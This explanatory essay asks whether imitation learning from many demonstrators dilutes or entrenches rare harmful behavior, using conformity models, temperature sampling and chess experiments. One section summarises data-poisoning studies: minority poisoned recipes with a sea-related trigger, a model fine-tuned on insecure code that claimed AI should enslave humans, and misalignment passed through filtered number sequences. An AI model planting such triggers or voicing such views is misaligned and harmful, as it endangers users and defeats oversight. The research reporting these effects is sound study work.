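# Does learning from many demonstrators dilute or entrench harmful minority behavior?

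## What it means to learn from many demonstrators

Many AI systems that write, converse or move objects learn by imitation. Developers collect records of what many people have done, such as web pages, answered questions or recordings of someone steering a robot arm, and train a system to produce more of the same. A few of those people behave harmfully. The trained system may behave harmfully less often than the group as a whole, about as often, or more often, and researchers have arguments and evidence for each outcome.

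Suppose a company hires 100 contractors to write answers for an AI assistant, and each explains how to replace a light switch at home. Ninety tell the reader to cut the power at the breaker first. Ten recommend leaving the power on and working carefully, a dangerous shortcut, because it saves a trip to the basement. The contractors are the *demonstrators*, which means any people or systems whose behavior is in the training data. The *pool* is their combined behavior as the learner receives it. The shortcut is the *harmful minority behavior*, and its frequency in the pool is 10 out of 100, or 0.10.

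After training, the company gives the assistant the same request a few thousand times and counts how often the shortcut appears. If it appears in 3 percent of the replies, the assistant *dilutes* the harm. At 10 percent it *preserves* the harm, and at 30 percent it *amplifies* it. These terms compare the assistant's rate with the demonstrators' rate and don't measure safety. An assistant that cuts the rate to one reply in a thousand has diluted the harm a hundredfold, but if a million people ask, it will still tell about a thousand of them to work on live wires.

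The rate of a behavior in the pool can differ from the share of demonstrators who show it, because some demonstrators supply more data than others. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained simulated robots by *behavior cloning*, in which a program learns to output the movement that a human operator made in the same situation. Inexperienced operators recorded half of the demonstrations in one training set, but they supplied 66 percent of the training material because their recordings were longer and the standard software draws material in proportion to length. Similarly, if ten of a hundred contractors are reckless and each writes twice as much as the others, those ten supply about 18 percent of the text.

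### How a model learns from the pool

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token more probable in that context. The procedure doesn't mark any token as good or bad advice. For the question about the light switch, training on ninety of the answers adjusts the parameters to favor the breaker, and training on the other ten adjusts them to favor the shortcut. In the ideal case, these adjustments balance when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

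Real training departs from the ideal case, and bias can enter before it begins. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers prepare a data pool by giving extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, filtering out toxic text, and deleting duplicates. A filter that detects the shortcut would make it less frequent. But the textbook notes that filters can also remove legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. Deleting duplicates could work against safety. If the ninety careful answers are nearly identical and each reckless one is worded differently, this step removes mostly careful answers.

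*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of language models with published training data, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so many of the demonstrators in a modern pool are machines.

Prediction may introduce its own biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) lists several, including a bias toward simple patterns and a bias toward frequent tokens, which receive more of the adjustments during training. But a model needs adjustments in proportion to frequency to copy its data faithfully. These adjustments bias it against rare behavior only if it runs short of training or capacity before it has fitted the rare cases.

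*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and developers would normally use the 100 contractors' answers at this stage. Training by reward often follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts with fine-tuning on demonstrations. People then compare several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far. The K2 Team used another form of reward for its largest model, in which automatic checkers scored the outcome of tasks such as searching, and training favored whatever had succeeded. A last round of fine-tuning on selected demonstrations repaired the remaining gaps.

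Reward of either kind reshapes attempts that a model already makes, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, so it cannot reinforce behavior so rare that the model never attempts it. A shortcut with a probability of 0.10 appears often enough for reward to act on it. Raters who know about wiring will mark it down, but the shortcut may escape that penalty if raters like short, confident answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this stage as a remedy, on the grounds that training in early models tended to amplify extreme texts and crowd out moderate ones. That claim would settle much of the dispute if it held generally, but the book offers no measurement to support it.

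The last point at which bias can enter is when the finished model answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The lower a setting called *temperature*, the more strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The same model can therefore preserve the shortcut at one temperature and dilute it at another, so a measured rate of harm applies to the model only at the temperature used.

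### What people copy, and from whom

The problem of learning from mixed teachers is older than machine learning. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) studied it in human societies with methods from population biology. They tracked how common a custom, belief or skill is, as a biologist tracks a gene across generations, and worked out how people's copying habits change its frequency. They kept their models simple to avoid substituting "an ill-understood model of the world for the ill-understood world", as quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books. The models consist of a population, a few rival behaviors, a starting frequency for each, and a rule for copying.

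The baseline rule is *unbiased transmission*, which means copying each behavior with a probability equal to its frequency. One newcomer in ten would then take up the shortcut. A *transmission bias* is any tendency to copy some behaviors more than their frequency alone would explain. The word carries no blame: Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, point out that "bias" here means a statistical departure from random copying, and a biased learner may do better or worse for it. The main biases are these:

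- *Conformist transmission* is copying the most common behavior with a probability higher than its frequency, so that in a society where 60 percent of people eat with chopsticks, a conformist newcomer has a better than 60 percent chance of using them.
- *Content bias* is copying a behavior more often because of what it is, as when the shortcut spreads because it is quick to read and easy to remember.
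- *Payoff bias* is copying a behavior more often because it appears to succeed, as when the ten who left the power on finish sooner and nobody happens to see an accident.
- *Prestige bias* is copying whatever admired or successful demonstrators do, including things that had no part in their success.

Conformity works against any rare behavior. The other biases can make a rare harmful behavior more or less common, depending on whether it or its safe alternative is more appealing, more visibly successful or practiced by more famous people. Prestige bias can also lead learners to copy unrelated traits from people they admire. *Model 4*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural change, gives the example of fans who copy a footballer's tattoos along with his training. If the ten reckless contractors were also the company's best writers, a learner who imitated the best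 writers would pick up the shortcut along with their prose.

The ten contractors were merely careless, but an attacker or an experimenter can plant a *poisoned example*, a training example chosen to instill an unwanted behavior. A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches a learned behavior on. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a minority, contained poison. The models answered ordinary questions harmlessly, but some of their answers were harmful when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

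Those answers had nothing to do with recipes, so they are a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned only on a narrow kind of bad behavior misbehaves broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the best-known instance in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and on unrelated questions it claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Comparing rates works poorly here because the fine-tuning data contained no such claims, so the rate to compare against is zero.

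### Three answers, and what divides them

The first view is that pooling dilutes rare harms. If ninety contractors are careful and ten take a reckless shortcut, a learner that favors common behavior will recommend the shortcut less than one time in ten. The second view is that a system trained to predict its pool reproduces the pool's proportions, so it will recommend the shortcut one time in ten. The third view is that pooling amplifies a rare harm whenever some property other than frequency determines what the learner copies and the harmful behavior has more of that property than the alternatives.

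Each of these could be true of some system, and much of the disagreement is about which conditions hold in practice. For example, suppose the company hires 9,900 more contractors, all careful. The shortcut's share of the pool drops from 0.10 to 0.001, but the ten reckless answers are still there. If the share determines what the system learns, the new data makes it much safer, but if a fixed number of examples is enough to teach a behavior, the new data helps much less.

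Context can matter more than either number. Suppose only the ten reckless contractors had answered a version of the request that mentions an old house. A model that fits this pool closely will recommend the shortcut nearly every time for old houses and almost never for other houses. Its average rate across the pool is still 0.10, so it preserves the harm. A tester who never mentions an old house will measure a rate near zero and report that the harm is gone.

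A model that leaves pretraining with the pool's exact proportions may not keep them after later training rewards the answers that raters or automatic checkers favor. Learning may also repeat, because an assistant's answers end up on web pages that become part of the next pool. In the model that Kunst and Mesoudi work through, unbiased copying leaves frequencies unchanged over any number of rounds, whereas even weak conformity eventually brings the more common behavior to 100 percent. A bias too slight to detect in one round of training could therefore determine the outcome after many rounds.

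### Where the analogy is loose

Boyd and Richerson's theory was about people, and applying it to neural networks is an analogy. The analogy is closest for proportions. The theory predicts what fraction of new learners take up a behavior, and the same arithmetic applies to the fraction of an assistant's replies that contain the shortcut, if the copying rule is the same. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They value language models for measuring the aggregate patterns of a culture, but advise against modeling AI systems as humanlike minds.

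A person learns from only a few demonstrators. In *Model 5*, the chapter of Mesoudi's tutorial on Boyd and Richerson's account of conformity, each newcomer meets three demonstrators picked at random, because three is the smallest number that can produce a majority. If 10 percent of contractors take the shortcut, about 73 percent of newcomers would meet three careful contractors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and never see the shortcut. A network in training normally gets the whole pool, so all ten reckless answers affect its parameters, even if only slightly.

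In these simple models, each person also settles on one behavior, an assumption that Kunst and Mesoudi make for convenience and call unrealistic. A network can instead store both the careful answer and the reckless one, with a probability for each, along with other behaviors that appear only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues describe "conditional personas", whole characters that a small cue in the prompt brings out. This difference is probably the most serious gap in the analogy, because a person in the models who adopts the safe method has given up the shortcut, but we can't infer the same about a network.

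A network can also acquire a trait that isn't visible in its training data. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. The tutorial's models of copying don't allow for this, because in them a learner can adopt only behavior observed in a demonstrator.

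## The case that pooling dilutes rare harms

People who do the same job tend to agree on what works but make different mistakes. One contractor forgets to turn off the breaker, another confuses two wires, and a third recommends the wrong size of screw. A learner that favors common behavior would keep the steps most contractors agree on and drop most of the individual mistakes, so it could give better advice than any one contractor.

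### A majority vote of three

Boyd and Richerson's equation for conformist transmission shows how large this effect can be. Each learner observes three demonstrators picked at random. The frequency of the shortcut in the pool is p, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 (none) to 1. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, list a learner's chance of adopting a behavior for each mix of demonstrators. For the shortcut, the list comes to this:

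| Reckless demonstrators among the three | Probability of meeting them | The same at p = 0.10 | Chance of taking up the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 0.027 | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 0.243 | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0.729 | 0 |

To find the share of learners who take up the shortcut, multiply the two probabilities in each row and add the results. The terms without D add up to p, which is unbiased transmission. The terms with D come from the two mixed groups. They are D·p²(1 − p) and −D·p(1 − p)², and they combine into a single correction. If p′ is the frequency among the learners, then

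p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it. Conformity therefore makes a behavior rarer if fewer than half of the demonstrators show it, and more common if more than half do.

When D is 1, learners follow a majority vote, taking up the shortcut only if at least two of their three demonstrators are reckless. The equation then reduces to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and a shortcut with a frequency of 0.10 falls to 0.028. It falls because 24 percent of learners meet exactly one reckless demonstrator. A third of these learners would copy the shortcut under unbiased transmission, but none do under the majority vote. If all the learners then teach a second group in the same way, the frequency falls to about 0.0023.

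The vote reduces the rarest harms by the largest factor. When p is small, p′ is roughly 3p², so a shortcut shown by one demonstrator in a thousand falls to about three in a million, a reduction of more than 300 times. At a frequency of 0.10, the reduction is less than four times. Larger samples also help. If each learner took the majority view of eleven contractors, a frequency of 0.10 would fall to about 3 in 10,000 in one step.

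### Temperature as conformity

A language model doesn't pick three contractors at random, so a second version of the theory fits it better. Kunst and Mesoudi use a formula in which learners respond to the frequency in the whole population, and a single number, f, sets how strongly they conform:

p′ = p^f / (p^f + (1 − p)^f)

Transmission is unbiased at f = 1. Setting f = 2 squares the odds, so a shortcut with odds of 1 to 9 drops to odds of 1 to 81, and its frequency falls from 0.10 to about 0.012.

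In *Conformity in mate choice*, a review of conformity in people and other animals, Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) recommend the same formula because it covers stronger conformity than Boyd and Richerson's equation. A learner who has seen only three demonstrators can't reliably tell which behavior is in the majority when the split is close to even. But some animals respond to such splits very sharply, almost as if they had counted everyone.

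The formula is also the one that software uses to apply temperature. Suppose a model's next token decides between the shortcut, with probability p, and the breaker, with probability 1 − p. The software takes the logarithm of each probability, divides it by the temperature T, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Dividing ln p by T and then undoing the logarithm gives p^(1/T). The shortcut's new probability is therefore

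p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

which is the conformity formula with f = 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to f = 2 and lowers the shortcut from 10 percent of answers to 1.2 percent. At 0.7 it appears in about 4 percent, and at 0.2 in about 17 answers per million. Temperatures above 1 work the other way: at 1.5, the shortcut rises to almost 19 percent.

Nöbel and colleagues also derive the formula from a simple account of choice, which explains why the two cases match. Each learner scores every behavior by the logarithm of its frequency, adds a random error to each score, and picks the behavior with the highest result. Learners nearly always pick the most common behavior when the errors are small, and pick rarer ones more often as the errors grow. Temperature corresponds to the size of the errors.

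The formulas match exactly, but lowering the temperature doesn't remove the shortcut from the model, whereas a conformist learner would give it up. The model still assigns the shortcut a probability of 0.10, and anyone who can raise the temperature can bring it back.

Temperature also acts on the model's own probabilities, which may no longer match the pool. *Instruction-tuned* models, which developers train further to follow requests, can be far more predictable than the material they learned from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model at temperature 1.0 was supposed to spread its answers over several digits in set proportions but gave the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. If later training has pushed the shortcut's probability above one half in this way, a lower temperature will make the shortcut even more common.

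### Why following the majority can pay

The equations favor common behavior whether it is good or bad, so they support dilution only if the common behavior is usually better. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) studied when a tendency to conform would benefit the person who has it. Boyd and Richerson had already found that it helps people who migrate between places that call for different behavior. Residents have mostly learned what works locally, so a newcomer who copies the most common behavior is more likely to get it right than one who copies a random resident.

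The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby saw a weakness in this argument. Just after the environment changes, the behavior that now works is rare and the outdated one is common. Tooby argued that conformity strong enough to preserve differences between groups should also be strong enough to keep the new behavior from spreading.

Henrich and Boyd tested the objection by simulation. The simulated environment switched at random between two states, each with its own best behavior. In every generation, people copied members of the previous one, could also learn from their own imperfect evidence, and sometimes migrated. Those with the right behavior survived slightly more often. Genes determined how strongly each person conformed and how much they relied on copying. Nearly everyone started with no tendency to conform or copy.

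Strong conformity evolved almost everywhere. When the environment had a 2 to 20 percent chance of changing each generation, D settled just below its maximum of 1. It stayed above 0.8 until that chance reached about 40 percent, then collapsed at higher rates. According to Nöbel and colleagues, conformity need not trap a population in outdated habits, because some individuals discover the new behavior for themselves, and once it is common enough, conformity speeds up its spread.

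The result depends on people having evidence about what works. In the simulation, conformity weakened when that evidence was poor, because the most common behavior was then hardly a better guide than a random person's. The quality of evidence can vary widely. In Henrich and Boyd's examples, people quickly learn from pain not to touch the radiator cap of an overheated engine, but they would find it extremely hard to learn from experience that long exposure to the sun can cause skin cancer 20 or 30 years later.

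A majority is a good guide where harm follows quickly and falls on the person who caused it. It's less reliable where harm is delayed, improbable or borne by someone else, because demonstrators can then repeat a harmful practice for years without finding out. Working on a live switch falls somewhere in between, since a shock is immediate but a person may take the shortcut many times without getting one.

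### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to machine learning in *Transcendence*. They asked how a model trained only to imitate could outperform each of its teachers, and identified low-temperature sampling as one answer.

Zhang and colleagues start with an ideal learner that has unlimited data and fits the pool perfectly. If its probabilities are left unchanged when sampling, this learner performs at the demonstrators' average, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's performance. To beat the best demonstrator, the learner has to favor common choices. They proved that sampling at a low enough temperature achieves this if and only if always making the most common choice would also beat that demonstrator.

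Pooling choices would dilute mistakes in at least two cases. In one, a single expert usually makes the right choice but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each of several experts is competent in one area and picks at random elsewhere. Suppose there are ten such experts and twenty possible moves in a chess position that only one of them understands. The right move gets a tenth of the total from that expert and a small share of everyone else's guesses, for 14.5 percent, while each wrong move gets 4.5 percent. Choosing the move with the largest share therefore gives the right answer, even though nine of the ten experts don't know it. This depends on the other experts guessing at random. If five of them shared one wrong idea, that move would have the largest share instead.

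Zhang and colleagues' theory applies temperature by dividing probabilities by T, whereas ordinary software divides their logarithms. Taken literally, their formula at T = 0.5 would raise a shortcut's probability from 0.10 to 0.17. The results still hold, because the proofs rely only on the limit as temperature approaches zero, where the two formulas agree. But the formula as written is unreliable for predicting what happens at an ordinary setting such as 0.7.

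Zhang and colleagues trained models on human chess games from Lichess. The models saw only written lists of moves, without the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games at each temperature tested against versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, which put the first about 500 points above the best players in its data. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions, as one would expect if low temperature removes occasional blunders. Averaged over all positions in a sample of games, the estimated chance of winning was only about 2 percentage points higher than at temperature 1.

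The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves varied less in the 1500 data than in the 1300 or 1000 data. In their interpretation, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Stronger players may share limitations, which a vote can't correct.

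This explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on a comparison of three datasets and the measure of diversity leaves out most middlegame positions, nearly all of which occur only once. The failure is still informative, because low temperature stopped helping at about the point where the theory suggests it should.

Almost every chess player blunders sometimes, whereas a reckless contractor may recommend the shortcut every time. This difference doesn't affect the arithmetic as long as nothing in the text reveals who is writing. The shortcut's frequency is 0.10 whether ten of a hundred contractors always recommend it or all hundred recommend it a tenth of the time. But if the reckless contractors have a recognizable style, a few sentences in that style could raise the model's probability of the shortcut above one half, and sampling at a low temperature would then favor it.

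### When the majority shares the error

The case for dilution therefore holds only if the harmful behavior is in the minority in each context, not just in the pool as a whole. The table shows what happens to a behavior when its share is below or above one half.

| Frequency in the pool | Majority vote of three | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
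| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Lowering the temperature dilutes a rare harm that is spread evenly across requests, but it can amplify one that is concentrated in a single type of request. Suppose that one sixth of the requests are about dimmer switches, that 60 percent of the answers to those requests recommend the shortcut, and that no answers about other switches do. The shortcut's frequency across the pool is still 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the assistant will recommend it in 69 percent of its answers about dimmers, or 11.5 percent of all answers. Near zero temperature, the assistant will recommend it in every answer about dimmers, or about 17 percent of all answers.

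Such clusters would be very unlikely if people made errors independently. If each of 100 contractors had a 10 percent chance of making a given mistake on each kind of request, regardless of what the others did, the chance of more than half making it on the same kind of request would be practically zero. But people read the same manuals, watch the same videos and copy one another. Nöbel and colleagues describe a well-known example from economics, in which diners choose between two restaurants. If the first three or four diners happen to guess wrong and pick the worse one, later diners see a crowd there and follow, until it looks as if a hundred people had each judged that restaurant better.

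A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested how much independence matters. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew some of them. For every fact an expert didn't know, the researchers substituted a wrong answer of the right type, such as another country, chosen separately for each expert. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text written from the experts' beliefs.

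A model trained on 100 experts, each of whom had only 20 percent of the facts right, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1.0, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The sampling rule can therefore determine whether a trained model keeps its teachers' errors or removes most of them.

The model could overcome the errors, even though they made up 80 percent of the pool, because they were scattered. About twenty experts agreed on the right answer to each question, while the other eighty disagreed among themselves. But Abreu and colleagues designed the errors to be independent. They say real errors rarely are, because people without expertise often share the same misconceptions, and they conclude that a majority vote is unreliable in such cases. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what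 they know, so that informed answers outnumber misconceptions on each topic.

This experiment shows that one half is the threshold only when there are exactly two behaviors. Denton and colleagues extend Boyd and Richerson's equation to any number of behaviors. With three demonstrators, a behavior becomes more common under conformity if its frequency is greater than the sum of the squares of all the behaviors' frequencies. The behavior that started out most common eventually takes over, even if it started without a majority.

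This rule can amplify a harmful minority as easily as a correct one. Suppose that 40 percent of contractors recommend the shortcut and 20 percent recommend each of three safe methods. The squares of these shares add up to 0.28, which is less than 0.40, so the shortcut spreads. At a temperature of 0.5, it rises from 40 to 57 percent of the answers.

### Tokens are not behaviors

Even a harmful behavior shown by 10 percent of demonstrators can become dominant in this way, because temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole behaviors. The conformity formula is exact only if a single token decides between the shortcut and the safe method. Suppose instead that the ten reckless contractors all begin with "Leave", while the ninety careful ones use thirty different openings, three contractors to each. "Leave" then has a probability of 0.10, and each of the other openings has a probability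 of about 0.03. At a temperature of 0.5, the assistant will begin with "Leave" in about 27 percent of its answers. At a temperature near zero, it will always begin with "Leave", and all of its advice will be reckless.

Careful advice could just as well be the more uniform kind, since people often repeat standard safety warnings word for word. Low temperature would then favor the careful answers even more than the formula predicts, but the result would depend on the contractors' phrasing as well as on how many of them are careful.

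One apparent remedy is to apply the exponent to complete answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that temperature already does this. At each step, temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the ways the answer could continue from a given token, then raises the total to a power. The alternative raises the probability of each complete answer to the power first, then adds up the results. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods generally give different results for any model that generates answers one token at a time.

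The difference can be large. Suppose the ten reckless answers are identical and begin with "Leave", while the ninety careful ones all begin with "First" but continue in ninety different ways. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, 0.10 and 0.90, and rescales them, so the reckless answer appears 1.2 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead gives the reckless answer a weight of 0.10², or 0.01, and each careful answer a weight of 0.01², for a total of 0.009 across all ninety. The reckless answer would then appear about 53 percent of the time.

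Karan and Du had a different purpose, to improve reasoning. By sampling in a way that approximates the second method, they got models that hadn't been trained by reward to nearly match models that had on mathematics problems. Likely answers in mathematics were therefore often correct. Mathematics is a favorable case, because a valid argument has to reach the right result while invalid ones can end almost anywhere. But harmful shortcuts tend to attract everyone who takes them for the same reason, so people who go wrong are likely to do so in the same way.

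A developer can hold a real vote on behaviors after sampling. The assistant writes several answers at temperature 1, and a person or program groups them by what they recommend, so that different phrasings of the same advice count together. The user then receives an answer from the largest group. With eleven answers and two possible recommendations, a shortcut with a probability of 0.10 would win about 3 times in 10,000. For the dimmer switches, where the shortcut has a probability of 0.60, it would win about 75 percent of the time.

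## The case that pooling preserves rare harms

Majority votes and low temperatures both shift a model's outputs away from the proportions it learned. An imitator used without either should reproduce the behavior of the ninety careful contractors and the ten reckless ones in roughly those proportions.

### Copying at random

The case for preservation starts from unbiased transmission. In *Model 1*, the first chapter of Mesoudi's tutorial, each newcomer picks one member of the previous generation at random and copies that person's behavior. If a share p of the previous generation takes the shortcut, each newcomer has a probability p of copying someone who does, so the expected share among newcomers is

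p′ = p

This is the conformity equation with D set to 0. It has no term for how harmful the behavior is, or how useful.

The equation describes an average, and small groups can stray far from it. Suppose ten apprentices each copy one contractor at random. On average, one takes up the shortcut, but 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) none does. If later apprentices learn only from these ten, the shortcut is gone for good, because none of the ten uses it. Change that comes only from chance in who copies whom is called *drift*. In Mesoudi's simulations, a behavior that started at 20 percent stayed there for 200 generations in a population of 10,000. In populations of 100, its share fluctuated widely, and sometimes one of the two behaviors disappeared.

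Drift usually eliminates a rare behavior. When members of a group copy each other at random, the chance that a behavior eventually becomes universal equals its starting frequency. A shortcut that starts at 10 percent therefore disappears from 90 percent of such groups and becomes universal in the other 10 percent. In groups of 100 that lose the shortcut, the loss takes about 50 rounds of copying on average. The mean frequency across all the groups remains 10 percent.

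Random copying is a baseline that may not describe how people learn. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, recount how archaeologists tested it on decorated pottery from prehistoric Germany. An early analysis found that the variety of motifs was compatible with random copying, but later work on the same pottery rejected that explanation.

A neural network is less exposed to drift than an apprentice because it trains on the whole pool. Chance still affects which behaviors get into the pool when developers assemble it. If one person in 10,000 shows some behavior, a pool of 100 demonstrators will miss it 99 percent of the time, while a pool of 100,000 will miss it about once in 22,000 tries. Any pool can still miss a behavior that is rare enough. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that however much text a model trains on, some rare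 phenomena will appear in that text exactly once.

A pool's effective size can also be smaller than its number of demonstrators. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* explains that the variety a population can sustain depends on its effective size, which is the size of an idealized population that copies at random and has the same amount of drift. If 100,000 answers all derive from a few dozen manuals, a practice missing from those manuals may also be missing from the pool.

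### What prediction training aims for

Language models have their own version of p′ = p. Training minimizes a quantity called *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −ln(probability), taken over the probabilities that the model gave to what the demonstrators actually did. If a share p of the answers recommend the shortcut and the model gives it a probability q, the cross-entropy is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

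The slope of the cross-entropy is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, positive when q is above p, and zero only when q = p. The model therefore minimizes cross-entropy by giving the shortcut exactly its frequency in the pool. When p is 0.10, the cross-entropy is 0.325 if the model assigns the shortcut a probability of 0.10. It rises to 0.470 if the model dilutes the shortcut to 0.01, and to 0.441 if the model amplifies it to 0.30. If the model gave the shortcut zero probability, the cross-entropy would be infinite.

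Zhang and colleagues use a general form of this result. Suppose there are k demonstrators, and demonstrator i gives answer y to request x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The ideal learner's probability is their average:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

If ten contractors always recommend the shortcut and ninety never do, they recommend it 10% of the time on average, and the expected harm to readers averages in the same way.

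At temperature 1, the result also holds for complete answers, however people phrase them. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if every token's probability matches the pool, the whole answer's does too. The reckless answers still make up 10 percent of the output whether the careful contractors use one opening or thirty. At low temperatures, the number of openings can change that share.

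The ideal learner has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, but real models train on finite data. They must respond to many requests that no demonstrator answered, and for those there is no frequency to match. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every request. That assumption fails if the reckless contractors mainly answer questions about old houses.

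Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely real training matches the frequencies in its data. Small models learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matches frequencies perfectly should give the correct solution 50 percent of the total probability it assigns to that solution and all the errors that could have been generated.

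When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, the correct solutions received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on the model's size. Much of the shortfall was because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59 percent. So training alone diluted scattered mistakes a little, even before anyone lowered the temperature, but mostly preserved systematic ones. A shortcut that people take for a shared reason looks more like a systematic error. However, Krestnikov found one false rule that training diluted somewhat, and can't fully explain why.

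*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar balance in four larger models after fine-tuning on pairs of contradictory facts. One model gave the two rival answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three were at least as even. The remaining probability went to other answers. Both tests used even splits, so they support frequency matching in general more than they support it for a behavior with a frequency of 10 percent or 0.01 percent.

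### An imitator that asks for help

Matching the pool one answer at a time doesn't guarantee similar results over a long series of actions. A robot electrician that makes one small error may reach a situation no demonstrator faced, where its training is little help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for settings like this, where nobody can start again after a mistake.

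Their imitator keeps a list of candidate descriptions of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's actions well. At each step it shortlists the candidates with the most weight and takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the shortlisted candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

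Suppose three candidates put the probability of the shortcut at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The imitator then takes the shortcut with probability 0.05, turns off the breaker with probability 0.85, and asks for help with probability 0.10.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that an event that would have been unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting throughout stays unlikely when the imitator acts. They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent whose clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidates and asked for help in roughly 490 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

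The theorem has demanding conditions. The candidates must include the true description of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The shortlist cutoff, α, should be well below the true description's initial weight, w, or the imitator may drop that description. The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The demonstrator must also remain available indefinitely to help at any step.

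The guarantee is also numerically weak. Let ε be the probability of the bad event over t steps with the demonstrator in control. Apart from a small correction, the limit on its probability with the imitator in control is

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27ε)]³

where s is the number of possible actions multiplied by (24/w + 12)/α³. Because ε appears only inside a logarithm, the limit shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, even a single step gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out, unless ε is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰. The theorem is therefore better evidence that safe imitation is possible in principle than a way to calculate the risk of a real system.

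Even a much tighter limit wouldn't remove a harm that the demonstrator already shows. A pool can serve as the demonstrator if a randomly chosen contractor answers each call for help. The shortcut then has a probability of 0.10 on every job and is practically certain to occur within a hundred jobs. One call for help in ten will also reach a reckless contractor.

The cautious rule limits amplification. As long as the true description is on the shortlist, the probability that the imitator takes the shortcut on its own is at most 0.10. If it asks for help with probability θ, the shortcut's total probability is at most 0.10 × (1 + θ). In the example with three candidates, the total is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.06, so the harm is diluted at first. But as the imitator learns more about the pool, the candidates converge, it stops asking, and the shortcut's probability rises to 0.10.

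### A small rate over many answers

A system that is no worse than the people it learned from can still produce many harmful answers. A harm that appears once in 10,000 answers will appear about 100 times in a million, and a popular assistant can write a million answers very quickly.

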